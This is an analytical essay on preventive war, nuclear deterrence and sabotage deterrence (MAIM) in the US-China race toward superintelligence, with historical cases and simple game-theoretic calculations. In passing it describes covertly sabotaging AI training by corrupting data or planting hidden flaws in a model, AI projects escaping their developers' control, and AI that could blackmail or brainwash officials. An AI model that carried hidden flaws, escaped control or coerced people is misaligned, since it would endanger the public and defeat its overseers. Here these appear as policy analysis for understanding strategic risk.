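Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The abstract of their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings. A state that already had AGI would have seen what AGI could do, and might expect to win with smaller losses. It would also be the declining state in Powell's sense, because its monopoly would be about to end.

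Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists four variables in their framework: the nature of the expected shift, the cost of preventive action, whether an attack would work, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first two correspond to terms in the inequality. Attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, so Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that experts who convince them of AI's importance could make war more likely. If AI spreads through economies and armed forces slowly, a state that has fallen behind may instead expect to catch up.

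*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that governments would launch a preventive attack. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might do more damage, but both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless.

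The two camps largely accept Powell's logic but disagree about his inputs. Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders expect a very large fall in p2 because they are examining what follows from the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders believe this yet, and they cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also doubt that an attack would succeed and expect c to be enormous. Katzke and Futerman directly answer only the last point, suggesting that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited.

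Disbelief among leaders is probably the least durable of these restraints. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. They also think a government that saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The beliefs of China's leaders are harder to establish. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China will watch American AI closely and the United States probably can't keep its technical progress secret, but influential people in China are more sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Beijing could realise this late and have little time to respond.

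### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice before, when a rival was trying to build its first nuclear weapon. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or considered doing so, to delay it from getting the bomb. They compared these pairs of states statistically with others and found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two had fought before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign-policy interests diverged.

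The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge widely. Since only China is an autocracy, the study's findings suggest that an American attack on China would be more likely than the reverse. The findings suggest little danger between the United States and Britain. Washington cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but there is no sign that American leaders considered bombing British facilities. These inferences are tentative because there have been few actual attacks, and several were on one country, Iraq.

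Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit far more firmly to a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme had made considerable progress by 1991, when war and then inspections stopped it. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 was more successful. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. This may be partly because Iraq was better able to continue without its reactor than Syria was.

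Several governments considered an attack and decided against it. In 1963 President Kennedy wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear programme, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following year found that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, and that an attack would do serious political damage. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

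In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Officials expected that a war could cause enormous casualties in South Korea, whose capital is within range of North Korean artillery. Former president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang, and his talks opened the way to an agreement that froze the reactor. In Powell's terms, c was very high in the Korean case, even though North Korea was much weaker, while in the Chinese case the Americans thought the shift in power was fairly small.

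An attacker may also be mistaken about what its rival is building. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it before its rivals can respond, and they may attack on ambiguous evidence. In their model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that isn't arming. They illustrate this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched partly over weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

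The attacks on Iran show how hard it is to end a programme by bombing it. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States bombed three of the most important sites nine days later. Iran's missiles killed about 30 people in Israel before a ceasefire. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The United States and Israel attacked again in early 2026, as part of a wider war in which Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

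In 2025 the attackers evidently judged that they could bear Iran's retaliation, especially after Israel had weakened Iran's allies and air defences the year before. But the strikes did not settle whether Iran might later build a bomb, and within a year the attackers were at war with it again. The bombing of the Amazon sites showed that a government would treat commercial data centres as targets in war. But it happened during a war already under way, so it is weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

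### From reactors to data centres

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked their programmes, but the Soviet Union considered attacking China after it had acquired them. Following border clashes in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck China's nuclear facilities. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier, but its arsenal was still small and vulnerable. Moscow did not attack, and the two sides opened border talks that October. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles towards the Dimona reactor in Israel, although Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons by then. Iraq was already losing a war with an American-led coalition. Neither case gives much reason to think that the United States or China would start a war by bombing the other's data centres. Both countries now have far larger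 arsenals than China had in 1969, so c would be higher.

The other big difference is what an attack would achieve. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account of preventive war does not explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The objection applies especially to a strike that only delays a rival. Suppose again that the declining state's chance of victory is about to fall from 0.50 to 0.10, and that a strike costs it 0.1 but only postpones the fall. The two states share the prize equally until the fall, and the declining state gets nothing afterwards. With d at 0.9, a strike that buys four periods is worth about 0.07 to the declining state, less than the 0.10 it could get by waiting. The strike must buy at least five periods to be worth more than waiting.

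An attack on an AI programme might not delay it for long. A developer can copy a trained model to another building, and most of the researchers who know how to make the next one would survive. Data centres can also be built quickly. xAI built the first part of its data centre in Memphis in about four months in 2024. Computing power is harder to replace than software, particularly for China, because American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips. An American strike might therefore delay China for longer than a Chinese strike would delay the United States.

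China would also have more to destroy. If American developers have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, as the Institute for Progress estimates, China would have to disable nearly 94% of the American total to bring the two sides level. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might still stop an important training run that depended on a few sites, but the attacker would have to know which sites they were and strike before the developer had a finished model to copy.

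The problem Debs and Monteiro describe could be worse in AI. A reactor or an enrichment plant has a limited range of uses, and inspectors can measure the material that goes in and comes out. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a more dangerous model, and a satellite image won't show which it is doing. If a government thought a strike would be very effective, it might attack a company that was only building a better office assistant.

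### What keeps a declining state from attacking

One condition for peace is that power shifts slowly or only a little. American developers have openly worked towards superintelligence for years, and no government is known to have used armed force to stop them. Part of the reason may be that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly steady, so neither government has seen the other suddenly pull ahead. A slowdown in AI progress would help to prevent such a sudden lead, but Cotton-Barratt favours a persistent slowdown over a temporary pause. He warns that progress could be more explosive after a pause, especially if some states had kept working in secret.

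Doubt about the size of the shift also makes a government less likely to attack, but the effect is weaker if leaders expect war to do them little harm. Suppose they think their chance of victory will either stay at 0.50 or drop to 0.10. With c at 0.1 and d at 0.9, the simple model predicts an attack once they put the probability of the drop above about 17%. With c at 0.3, the threshold rises to about 44%. Doubt about AI therefore does much more to prevent an attack between states that expect war to do them great harm. Showing leaders evidence that AI is less powerful than they fear would reassure them only if the evidence really supported that conclusion and they trusted its source.

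The harm an attacker would expect to suffer is the most reliable restraint between the United States and China, because leaders don't need to understand AI to fear a nuclear war. It also helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic don't resort to force when the other pulls ahead, though the law also limits what either could do with a lead. Britain already depends on American AI and could not hope to stop the American lead by force. More importantly, its leaders do not think conflict with the United States is inevitable, and the perceived inevitability of conflict is the fourth of Burdette and Demelash's variables.

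Besides increasing an attacker's likely losses, governments can make an attack less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, regardless of who is winning the race. According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash's paper also suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Spreading computers across more sites would reduce the damage from any single strike. But a rival that saw the work begin might feel pressure to attack before it was finished, so governments would do better to build this protection early, while a decisive advance still looked distant.

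A declining state also has to choose when to attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A nuclear reactor has a recognisable deadline, because bombing it after it has started could spread radioactive material. This was one of Israel's reasons for attacking Osirak when it did. AI models improve gradually, often out of public view, so leaders can always delay to gather more intelligence. A publicly declared national project to build superintelligence could remove some of this ambiguity, especially if it named a completion date or gathered the necessary chips at a few known sites.

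## Deterrence by nuclear retaliation and by sabotage

Nuclear weapons discourage an attack only if enough of them would survive it for the country to retaliate. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a first strike a second-strike capability. The United States and China both have one, and nuclear retaliation accounts for most of the harm either would expect from attacking the other. Superintelligence might weaken this capability, which is one reason a rival's progress in AI looks threatening. Some writers hope the newer threat of sabotaging any bid for AI dominance could discourage governments from making one.

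### How a second strike keeps the peace

For most of history, an army had to beat another army before it could do much harm to the population behind it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons mattered so much because they let even a losing state destroy the winner's cities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon illustrates this with North Korea. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. The United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has also been unable to make North Korea give up those weapons.

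Weapons that can survive an attack also reduce the pressure to fire first. Suppose a government in a nuclear crisis would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first, and 60 if it struck first itself, because the rival would retaliate with its remaining weapons. If the government puts the chance of a rival attack at q, its expected damage from waiting is 100q, so it strikes only if q is above 0.6. If AI helped it destroy more of the rival's forces and cut the damage from retaliation to 20, it would strike at any q above 0.2. The rival can make the same calculation, so it would have more reason to fear an attack and strike early itself. A partial first-strike capability can therefore make a crisis more dangerous, even if no leader would use it in calmer times. Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear more likely to cause a nuclear war than a planned attack.

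The historical record is encouraging but short. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war, and Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give nuclear deterrence much of the credit. Nuclear powers have still fought smaller wars, as India and Pakistan did over Kargil, in Kashmir, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the dispute then matters at least as much as how strong it is. A government that thought a rival's AI threatened its survival would probably accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

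### Three ways to disarm a nuclear power

A state could escape this balance only by destroying its rival's weapons before launch, stopping them in flight, or blocking the order to fire. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "strategic monopoly" for an AI-enabled advantage that overcomes nuclear deterrence. It distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could cripple its rivals' infrastructure with cyberattacks or overwhelm them with drones but would still be deterred by their nuclear missiles.

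Countries protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hiding them on submarines and on trucks that keep moving. AI might find them by combining faint signals from satellites, radar and underwater sensors. Even then, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once. The table shows the chance of destroying every launcher, given the chance of destroying each one. The figures are illustrative and assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

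| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

In practice, failures might occur together, since one error in the targeting software could spare dozens of launchers. Fearon mainly argues that the attacker could not know its chances beforehand, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody can rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. He draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the sensor data may be too hard for any computer, and that the defender can always make the problem harder with decoys. If the oceans did become transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines to lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, which an enemy's submarine hunters cannot reach. Transparent oceans would be a harder problem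 for Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. They would weaken it against Russia but would hardly affect its relations with the United States, since neither ally relies on nuclear threats to keep the other from attacking.

Fearon is even more sceptical about a perfect missile defence. An attacker can use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, send decoys with them, or avoid missiles altogether. Partly out of concern about American missile defences, Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Fearon cites the drug trade and the drones that Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia to attack airfields as evidence that even determined governments cannot stop everything at the border.

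A cyberattack on the command system would not require finding submarines, but the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its rival recovered. Governments can isolate these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. Fearon admits he has no countermeasure if AI could brainwash or blackmail officers and leaders, but adds that a state with that power would hardly need to worry about its rival's missiles.

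### Is a decisive advantage attainable?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, have examined the same three possibilities. They also expect deterrence to survive, as suggested by the title of their 80,000 Hours interview, *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*. They take the question seriously because a state that escaped deterrence could threaten and coerce its rivals in ways no other state could. Pimpale (2026) is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he notes that military planners have long considered attacks to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces, and argues that a large enough lead in AI could make such an attack feasible.

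People have predicted the end of mutual assured destruction before. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that American forces were becoming able to destroy Russia's long-range arsenal in a surprise attack. They repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Nobody has tested their claim. Russia has kept adding new kinds of weapons, which fits Fearon's expectation that a threatened state will adapt.

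The weakest point in Fearon's case is that adapting takes time. A government must notice the danger, agree on a response, pay for it and build it, and Fearon accepts that its speed would depend on politics and organisation. If AI progress were very fast, the defender might have to rely on forces designed for an earlier threat. The attacker would also face delays, because a design for an ocean-wide sensor network is useless until factories have made the sensors and ships have laid them, and a rival could see much of that work. A disarming strike would become more plausible if AI sped up manufacturing as much as research and only one side had that AI.

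Some of the countermeasures would also be dangerous. Missiles that take no instructions after launch are safe from hackers, but nobody can call them back. Nuclear devices hidden abroad could fall into the wrong hands or go off by accident. Even if deterrence survived, an unintended nuclear war could become more likely.

Delaney's review of this debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way, from an overwhelming one, with which it would also suffer almost no harm. A country that could defeat China but would probably lose one or two cities would have only a decisive advantage, and its leaders might well decide to leave China alone. Delaney considers one speculative method, swarms of tiny drones that would block missile launchers with small explosions, and expects it to leave dozens of warheads in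 working order. He still sees about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. A technical argument that their missiles were safe might not change Chinese leaders' minds in time.

### The threat to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The owner of a project to build superintelligence could dominate its rivals if the project succeeded, or endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that either threat would lead rivals to disable the project before it was complete.

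The escalation ladder described by Hendrycks and colleagues starts with espionage, in which spies read the developer's messages and learn which computers matter. The next step is covert sabotage. An insider corrupts training data, or a hacker makes chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If that is not enough, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power systems, and then bomb the data centre or its power plant. The top steps are attacks on many data centres at once and threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks could do enough.

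*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the leading powers, because it needs no treaty, only a motive and a vulnerable target. Training the largest models takes huge, hot, expensive buildings that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. A shorter version in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts only that MAIM will become the default once governments recognize the possibility.

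Hendrycks and colleagues think the arrangement would need upkeep. They want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities, allow some inspection and agree not to fortify their AI projects. The model for the last is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for a safer arrangement, and do not expect it to last decades.

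### Drawing a line and seeing it crossed

A threat can deter only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger it. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because an incoming missile is hard to mistake for anything else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no similarly obvious trigger, because a developer could approach superintelligence through hundreds of small improvements, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

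Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose a specific red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They add that vague lines can work too. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. This comparison supports only part of their case, because a blackout is visible within minutes, whereas the automation of a company's research is gradual and hidden from outsiders.

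David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that once many AIs have taken over the research, there may be too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections the process takes months or years. But drawing the line earlier causes other difficulties. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They can also improve it considerably after the main training run.

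Inspections could help rivals see whether one of them had crossed the line, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot see and would therefore already need the inspections to make the threat. It could instead make threats unrelated to AI until its rival let inspectors in, but he considers this unprecedented and close to blackmail. Espionage may provide some of the information that inspections would. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so foreign governments may already know a good deal about what happens inside them.

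### Sabotage that works without starting a war

Even if a government saw the line crossed, Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop the project. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a standard example of successful cyber sabotage, but he estimates that it damaged only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The results of such games depend heavily on what their designers assume, but no better test exists.

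Delaney's review mentions a subtler kind of sabotage, in which China could plant hidden flaws in an American model or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then not dare to use the model for anything important, even if it worked perfectly. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article also treats stealing a model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft might also make violence less likely, since a state that can copy the leading model has less need to bomb the building where it runs.

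Whether the conflict would stay limited depends on how the victim responds. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, so China might judge that sabotaging American AI was riskier than letting it advance. In that case, nuclear deterrence would undermine MAIM. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that a mild response might not protect an AI project, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept the destruction of its own weaker AI industry in exchange for destroying the leader's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse, but more severe threats may be less credible.

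Keeping sabotage secret lowers the risk of retaliation but makes the sabotage less effective as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked, because the prospect of failure is enough to discourage a project. However, if the developers mistake an attack for a software fault, it will slow them down without warning anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to show what a state will not tolerate, which requires the victim to realise what happened and who did it.

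The location of data centres raises a similar conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want them in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mueller points out that putting them near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable, because an attack would be much more provocative. A government that followed his reasoning would make an attack less likely but far deadlier if one happened.

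Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object to the arrangement as a whole. They fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, ready to attack on a misreading. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on striking first for enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But they argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and would be worse if rivals had no agreed steps short of war. This is a fair reply to critics who offer no alternative, but Mazarr does propose one, in which both countries promise not to attack each other's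 AI and make their own systems harder to destroy.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran's drone strikes were the first practical demonstration that data centres are vulnerable in war. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iran attacked several Gulf states the next day. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates. According to Fortune (2026), a drone also damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby.

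AWS groups its data centres in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails. Iran's drone strikes put two of the three out of action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, and Iran confirmed that it had meant to hit Amazon. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services went down. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a slow recovery because of the physical damage. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

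The attacks support Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, that a large commercial data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. Disabling one did not take a hypersonic missile. But the sites were within easy reach of Iran, unlike the American mainland, and they served ordinary customers rather than training the most advanced models. The damage interrupted services but did not stop any known AI project.

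The United States was already bombing Iran, and the host countries had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so this case doesn't show how Washington would react if a nuclear power destroyed a data centre in Virginia to slow down American AI. It does suggest that in a war over something other than AI, such as Taiwan, both sides might target each other's data centres from the start. The US armed forces run some software on AWS, including a version of Claude, which makes it harder to argue that such data centres are purely civilian.

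### Preventing a war and preventing superintelligence

MAIM requires a government to give up a technology that it may regard as the key to its security and wealth, whereas nuclear deterrence only requires it to refrain from attacking, which is usually a small sacrifice. Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would be enough to make a state stop its project, because a state that stopped out of fear would lose about as much as one whose project a rival had wrecked.

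Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. The project is worth starting if 10(1 − s) is more than 1, so sabotage deters it only if it works more than 90% of the time. Now suppose that going ahead also brings a 10% chance of a war in which the government would lose 50. The project's cost plus the expected loss from war is then 6, so sabotage that works just over 40% of the time is enough. On these numbers, MAIM deters much better if it might start a war, although its purpose is to avoid one. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion, arguing that if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat must grow to include punishment beyond AI, with a much greater risk that fighting gets out of control.

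Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. These effects would help, but less than deterring the project altogether. A more pessimistic article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both countries would keep racing even if they knew the technology was unsafe, because the winner would keep the whole prize while everyone shared the risk of extinction.

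Nuclear deterrence also has much more evidence behind it than deterrence by sabotage. Nuclear powers have gone through many crises since 1949 in which they might have started a major war, and they never did. Governments have had far fewer chances to test MAIM, and their actions so far give it little support. Leading AI companies openly plan to automate their own research, which Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter, and no government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage them for it. Abecassis asks why rivals have done so little beyond export controls. Covert sabotage could have gone unnoticed, and governments may not yet believe that superintelligence is close.

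Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will delay American AI by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies three estimates: 70% that China expects to be disempowered, 60% that it then carries out sabotage severe enough to cause such a delay, and 60% that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's judgements, and he regards the three steps as largely independent. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17% that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down.

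MAIM is of little use between companies or between allied states. The law already prohibits OpenAI and Anthropic from sabotaging each other. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about an American project that might escape control. But Britain relies on the United States for the missiles on its nuclear submarines, and would almost certainly object in private before it considered sabotage.

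Abecassis would set the threshold for a response much earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or concentrates them in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than a model's capabilities, so a state that threatened to respond could be more confident of knowing when to do so. But governments would have to hold back a great deal of useful and harmless AI along with the dangerous kind, and the countries furthest ahead would have the most to give up.

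## Promises of restraint and ways to check them

A country that leads in AI could also try to make its lead less frightening, so that its rivals see less reason to attack or sabotage it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). They define restraint as a policy of not threatening an adversary's survival, even if AI made that easy. The United States could adopt this policy and still build the most capable AI, so it would give up less than by leaving the race.

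Patell and Guest argue from American self-interest. They think a preventive war with China would be extremely costly even if the United States won, so keeping the ability to crush China later may not be worth the risk of such a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a nuclear war. The government would have to make the promise even though companies build the AI, because the armed forces can buy the companies' systems and foreigners may not distinguish the companies from the government. Xiao, whom Patell and Guest quote, found that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

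### How much reassurance is enough

China's leaders would only have to trust the promise enough to think the danger too small to justify a war. The simple version of Powell's model, with the same illustrative numbers as before, shows how small the danger would have to be.

Let q be the chance that a state's rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it, in which case the state gets nothing from then on. Otherwise its chance of winning a war stays at 0.5, and it can later get what it would win by fighting, 0.5 − c. With the future again weighted at 0.9, its rival can offer it at most 0.1 for the present period, so the state attacks if

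0.5 − c > 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × (0.5 − c).

If war costs 0.1, this condition becomes 0.4 > 0.1 + 0.36 × (1 − q), which holds only if q is above about 0.17. If war costs 0.3, it becomes 0.2 > 0.1 + 0.18 × (1 − q), which holds only if q is above about 0.44. These thresholds match the earlier ones for a state that fears its chance of victory will drop to 0.10, because that state would also get nothing later.

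A promise of restraint affects only one of the three chances that multiply to give q, the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose China's leaders put the chance that it is possible at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then get it at 70%. Then q is 0.42 times the chance of use. If war costs 0.1, Washington has to persuade them that the chance of use is below about 40%. If war costs 0.3, it doesn't have to persuade them of anything, since q cannot exceed 0.42. But if AI progress convinced them that the United States was certain to gain a decisive advantage, the promise would have to bring the chance of use below 17% if war costs 0.1, or below 44% if it costs 0.3.

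If China expected to catch up eventually, an American promise of restraint would have to hold only until then. British leaders probably need little such reassurance, because they would think the United States very unlikely to use its advantage to destroy Britain.

### Five ways to make a promise believable

A bare promise is weak evidence, because a government that planned to dominate China would make the same promise. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signals, which are acts that make a promise or threat believable because an insincere state would lose too much by doing them. They also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the ability to break the promise.

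| Mechanism | Example | When the state pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Only if it breaks the promise |
| Sunk costs | Money spent on making AI follow agreed rules | Now, whatever it does later |
| Installment costs | A commitment to fund that work every year | Later, whatever it does |
| Reducible costs | A deposit that it forfeits by breaking the promise | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping the promise |
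| Foreclosure guarantees | AI that cannot help to attack another country | It loses the option of attacking |

Sunk costs fail as signals of restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that a war would cost the United States 2, and that dominating China would be worth 10 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. China will attack unless the United States pays for a signal. A restrained government would pay up to 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 12 to avoid the war and remain free to dominate China later. It would therefore match any payment a restrained government would make, and China would learn nothing. Installment costs have the same weakness, since the government pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

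A government that ties its hands loses something only if it breaks its promise. If it would lose at least 10, even an aggressive government would do no better by breaking the promise. China still wouldn't know which kind of government it faced, but this would matter less. A deposit of at least 10 would work the same way. Patell and Guest borrow the idea of reducible costs from Quek, whose example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight. That government recovers part of the expense only if war comes, because the shelters reduce its losses. A government signaling restraint would instead recover its payment by keeping the peace.

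The gains from domination might be enormous, however. If they were worth 100 instead of 10, a penalty of 10 would no longer deter a country from breaking its promise. A damaged reputation may also matter less to a country that no longer needs others' cooperation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, especially if they benefited. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They expect reputation to keep some value, because ruling by force may be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else peacefully, but they doubt it would be enough.

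They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge change or change their minds. In their model, a restrained government turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. China attacks if p is greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance above 10% is enough, even if every current American leader is sincere. China would have grounds for such doubts, since President Trump withdrew in 2018 from the nuclear agreement that the Obama administration made with Iran in 2015.

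American institutions could make a sudden change of course harder. A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. The wording of such a law would matter. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 bill covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, whereas an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Regular diplomacy could also help by giving China more recent evidence of American intentions at each meeting, although private assurances are easy to give.

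### Rules for models, limits in chips and assets in escrow

AI developers publish documents, often called model specifications, that set out how their models should behave. The United States has pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest suggest that developers write this principle into their specifications, so that a model would refuse to help conquer or subjugate a country. The government could add audits and a public procedure for changing the specifications.

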